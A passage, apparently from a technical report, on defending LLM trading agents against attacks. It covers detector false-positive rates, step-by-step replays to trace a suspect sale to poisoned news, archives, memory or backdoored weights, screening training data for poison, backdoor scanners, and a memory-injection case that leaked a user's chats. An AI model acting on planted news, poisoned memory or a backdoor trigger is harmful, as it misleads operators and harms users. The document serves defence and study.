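A false-positive rate of 1% per item also produces a much higher rate per decision. If the agent reads 50 genuine items before each decision and errors are independent, the chance that the detector flags at least one is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. If the agent made one decision a day and every alarm stopped trading for that day, it would be idle on about two days in five. Reducing the order size or requesting confirmation would disrupt trading less.

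### Comparing defences at the same false-positive rate

Most detectors give each item a score and flag those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more false items and also blocks more genuine ones, so a detection rate means little without the false-positive rate. The figures below are invented.

| Detector | False items caught | Genuine items flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A, usual threshold | 90% | 5% |
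| A, stricter threshold | 55% | 1% |
| B | 70% | 1% |

Detector A seems better at its usual threshold, but B catches more when both flag 1% of genuine items.

Wang and Saxena recommend comparing defences in this way and publishing results for a range of thresholds. Their reference points are the agent without a defence, which has an attack success rate of 61.7%, and their central aggregator, at 9.5%. They count almost no false positives for either. However, they also say that a text-only defence would materially improve on the aggregator if it halved the attack success rate while flagging no more than 5% of real news. If they mean half of 61.7%, about 31% of attacks would still succeed, and the defence would be worse than the aggregator on both measures.

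They measure false positives on runs that use ordinary news for the same stocks, with nothing added, which raises the problem described earlier for arrests and resignations. If that news contains no surprising events, a defence could block every true report of an arrest and still have a false-positive rate of 0%. A fair comparison would also include genuine breaking news, such as past takeovers and resignations.

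### Replaying a suspect trade

If an attack gets past these checks, the operator may see only an unexplained sale of Norvale shares. The operator can use the formula from the beginning, a = π_θ(m, x, R(S), h), to look for the cause. They repeat the decision with the original prices, news, archive, memory and model, then replace these step by step to see when the agent no longer sells.

This procedure follows from the definitions of the attacks. Nobody appears to have validated it on trading agents. However, Wang, Alam and colleagues replicated other incidents using a similar comparison with and without the suspected cause.

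The operator first runs the original input many times to see how often the agent sells. They then make each change in the table and keep it in place for the following steps.

| Step | If the agent now stops selling | If it still sells |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Remove the suspect news item, or correct the suspect price | The item or price contributed to the sale. If it was false, this suggests evasion. | Another input may be responsible, or the archive or memory may hold a copy of the claim. |
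| Restore an earlier archive | Something added since then contributed, which may be retrieval-data poisoning. | The archive alone doesn't explain the sale. |
| Restore an earlier memory | A later note contributed, which may be memory poisoning. | The fault may be in the weights, or the sale may have been reasonable. |
| Swap in an earlier or independently trained model | The original weights may be at fault, or the two models may simply judge the same input differently. | The cause may be an input that the operator missed, or both models may have learned the same fault. |

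A replay shows what influenced the sale, but not whether the information was false. Removing the report would stop the sale even if the regulator really did suspend Norvale's licence, so the operator has to check the facts separately.

Restoring an earlier archive removes everything added since, including genuine articles. If the agent then stops selling, the operator can put half of the newer documents back, run the test again, and keep halving the group that contains the cause. Finding one responsible document among 1,000 would take about ten rounds. The software has to search the archive again in each round, because another copy of the false report may replace the one the operator removed.

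An earlier copy of the memory may also lack genuine records that the agent needs. For example, if the copy predates the purchase of the 50 shares, the agent may stop selling only because its memory no longer shows that it owns them. The operator should restore the correct holdings before drawing any conclusion.

### Backdoors, multiple causes and chance

A backdoor can look like evasion in this procedure, because removing the item that contains the trigger in the first step also stops the sale. The operator could then run the original input on an independently trained model. If that model doesn't sell, the original model may have a backdoor, or the second model may just be less likely to act on the report.

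A better test is to put the suspected trigger into harmless sentences. If the original model sells after reading the trigger in a report about a new office, and an independent model doesn't, a fault in the weights becomes much more likely. If the suspected trigger is Norvale's name, the operator can replace it with another bank's name and leave everything else the same.

Several causes can also act at once. A false post and a false note may each be enough to make the agent sell, so removing only one has no effect. Or the agent may sell only when it reads both, so removing either one stops the sale. To separate these cases, the operator can test every combination of original and clean versions. The news, archive, memory and model give 16 combinations, or 320 runs with 20 runs of each. At Wang and Saxena's estimate of $0.0005 per call to GPT-4o-mini, that would cost about 16 cents if each run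 makes one call. Testing larger models or agents that make many calls would cost much more.

Some agents' decisions vary by chance, so an operator needs repeated runs to test whether a news item changed the decision. If the agent sells in 18 of 20 runs with the item and in 5 of 20 without it, the item almost certainly had an effect. A drop from 4 of 5 to 2 of 5 could easily be chance. How many runs are needed depends on the agent. Wang and Saxena's agent never changed its decision in clean reruns, whereas Zhang and Stadie's forecasters sometimes did.

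*A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025) argues that agent failures often come from interactions between models, memory, outside services and users, which makes them hard to reproduce or trace. Hosted models add another difficulty, because the provider may have changed or withdrawn the version used for the trade. If replaying the original input no longer produces the original decision, the replay can't show what caused it.

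### Records to keep before an attack

A replay requires the exact text the model received, the prices and their source, the retrieved documents, the agent's notes, the operator's instructions, and the model's version and settings. Links to news items aren't enough, because the attacker can delete a post, as happened after the theft from Grok's wallet. The operator also needs dated copies of the archive and memory.

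Rizvani and colleagues recommend that news vendors record each headline's source and retrieval time and say how they clean the text. This information, along with the stored page code and displayed version, would help an investigator find where a headline changed. If the vendor's copy contains the Cyrillic letters, the headline was altered before the operator received it.

Records of origin would be especially useful for memory. Suppose each note links to the items the agent read when writing it. After discovering that the report about Norvale was false, the operator could find the 20 later refusals based on that report to buy the stock, even if the agent had worded each one differently. Over time, however, many unrelated notes might link back to the report because the agent had reread the false note before writing them. The operator would therefore have to check the linked notes rather than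 delete them all.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack in which a malicious website or document planted instructions in the long-term memory of ChatGPT's Mac application, which then kept sending the user's conversations to the attacker. The paper argues that outside content should not have been able to change memory that the application treated as trusted. A trading agent could follow the same rule by storing claims from the news separately from records of its own trades.

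### Screening training data

False alarms are a smaller problem when a developer screens training data than when an agent reads live news. In Souly and colleagues' study, 250 poisoned documents were enough to affect a model trained on 260 billion tokens. The poisoned documents averaged about 1,680 tokens, so the training text equalled about 155 million documents of that length. A detector that wrongly flagged 0.1% of them would flag about 155,000 genuine documents. Almost every alarm would be false, but the developer could discard all the flagged documents and lose only about a thousandth of the data.

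The detector wouldn't need to find every poisoned document. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, so removing 150 of the 250 might have been enough in that experiment. But a real detector might not find 60% of them, and NIST warns that finding poisoned data may be very difficult. An attacker who expected the screening could also plant more documents.

### Scanning a model for backdoors

Screening training data comes too late if the model has already learned from poisoned examples, and an operator who uses someone else's model usually can't see the data it was trained on. So researchers have developed ways to look for backdoors in the trained model.

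*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes Microsoft's scanner, *Trigger in the Haystack*, which needs no advance knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour it causes. For backdoors that always produce the same output, the scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models (87.8%) and wrongly flagged none of 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, the false-positive rate is uncertain, since a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still clear all 13 about 5% of the time.

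The scanner did less well on backdoors that made models write insecure code, where the output varies. It reconstructed a working trigger for most of the six models, but not all. A trading backdoor might also be difficult, because its output could be the single word "sell", which a clean model also produces on many days.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) looks for signs of a backdoor in how fine-tuning changed a model's weights. The original test wrongly flagged two of six clean models because they were trained with a different learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights. Adjusting for the size of the changes removed both false positives, and the test still found every backdoored model in that run. For Qwen models, however, the threshold is based on a single clean model, so the false-positive rate is practically unknown.

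Other methods monitor the model while it runs. *SpecGuard* (2026) has a second model predict the first one's reply and raises an alarm when the predictions match the actual reply poorly. Most of its false alarms come from short, clean replies, which could be a serious problem for trading agents because their replies may be as short as "sell, 50 shares". The method can also miss a backdoor that both models have learned, as can a replay with a second model.

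*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* also cites tests in which simple classifiers used a model's internal activity to detect when it was about to act on a backdoor. Their AUROC was above 99%, meaning that a randomly chosen case with the backdoor active scored higher than a randomly chosen normal case more than 99% of the time. AUROC doesn't give the false-positive rate at a particular threshold, which an operator would need to know if backdoors rarely activate.

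A scan can sometimes reveal the subject of a trigger without finding the trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a model that repeats a hateful sentence when a prompt begins with a certain deployment marker. The method's top suggestions were phrases about deployment, but none activated the backdoor. An investigator could use such suggestions to choose what to test next, but they wouldn't prove the model has a backdoor.

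These tests involved fixed phrases, insecure code and other behaviours unrelated to trading, so their error rates may not apply to a model that misjudges one company. Most of the methods also need access to the model's weights or internal activity, which providers of hosted models don't normally give their customers, so only the provider can scan the model with them. A customer can still rerun a suspicious decision on another provider's model.
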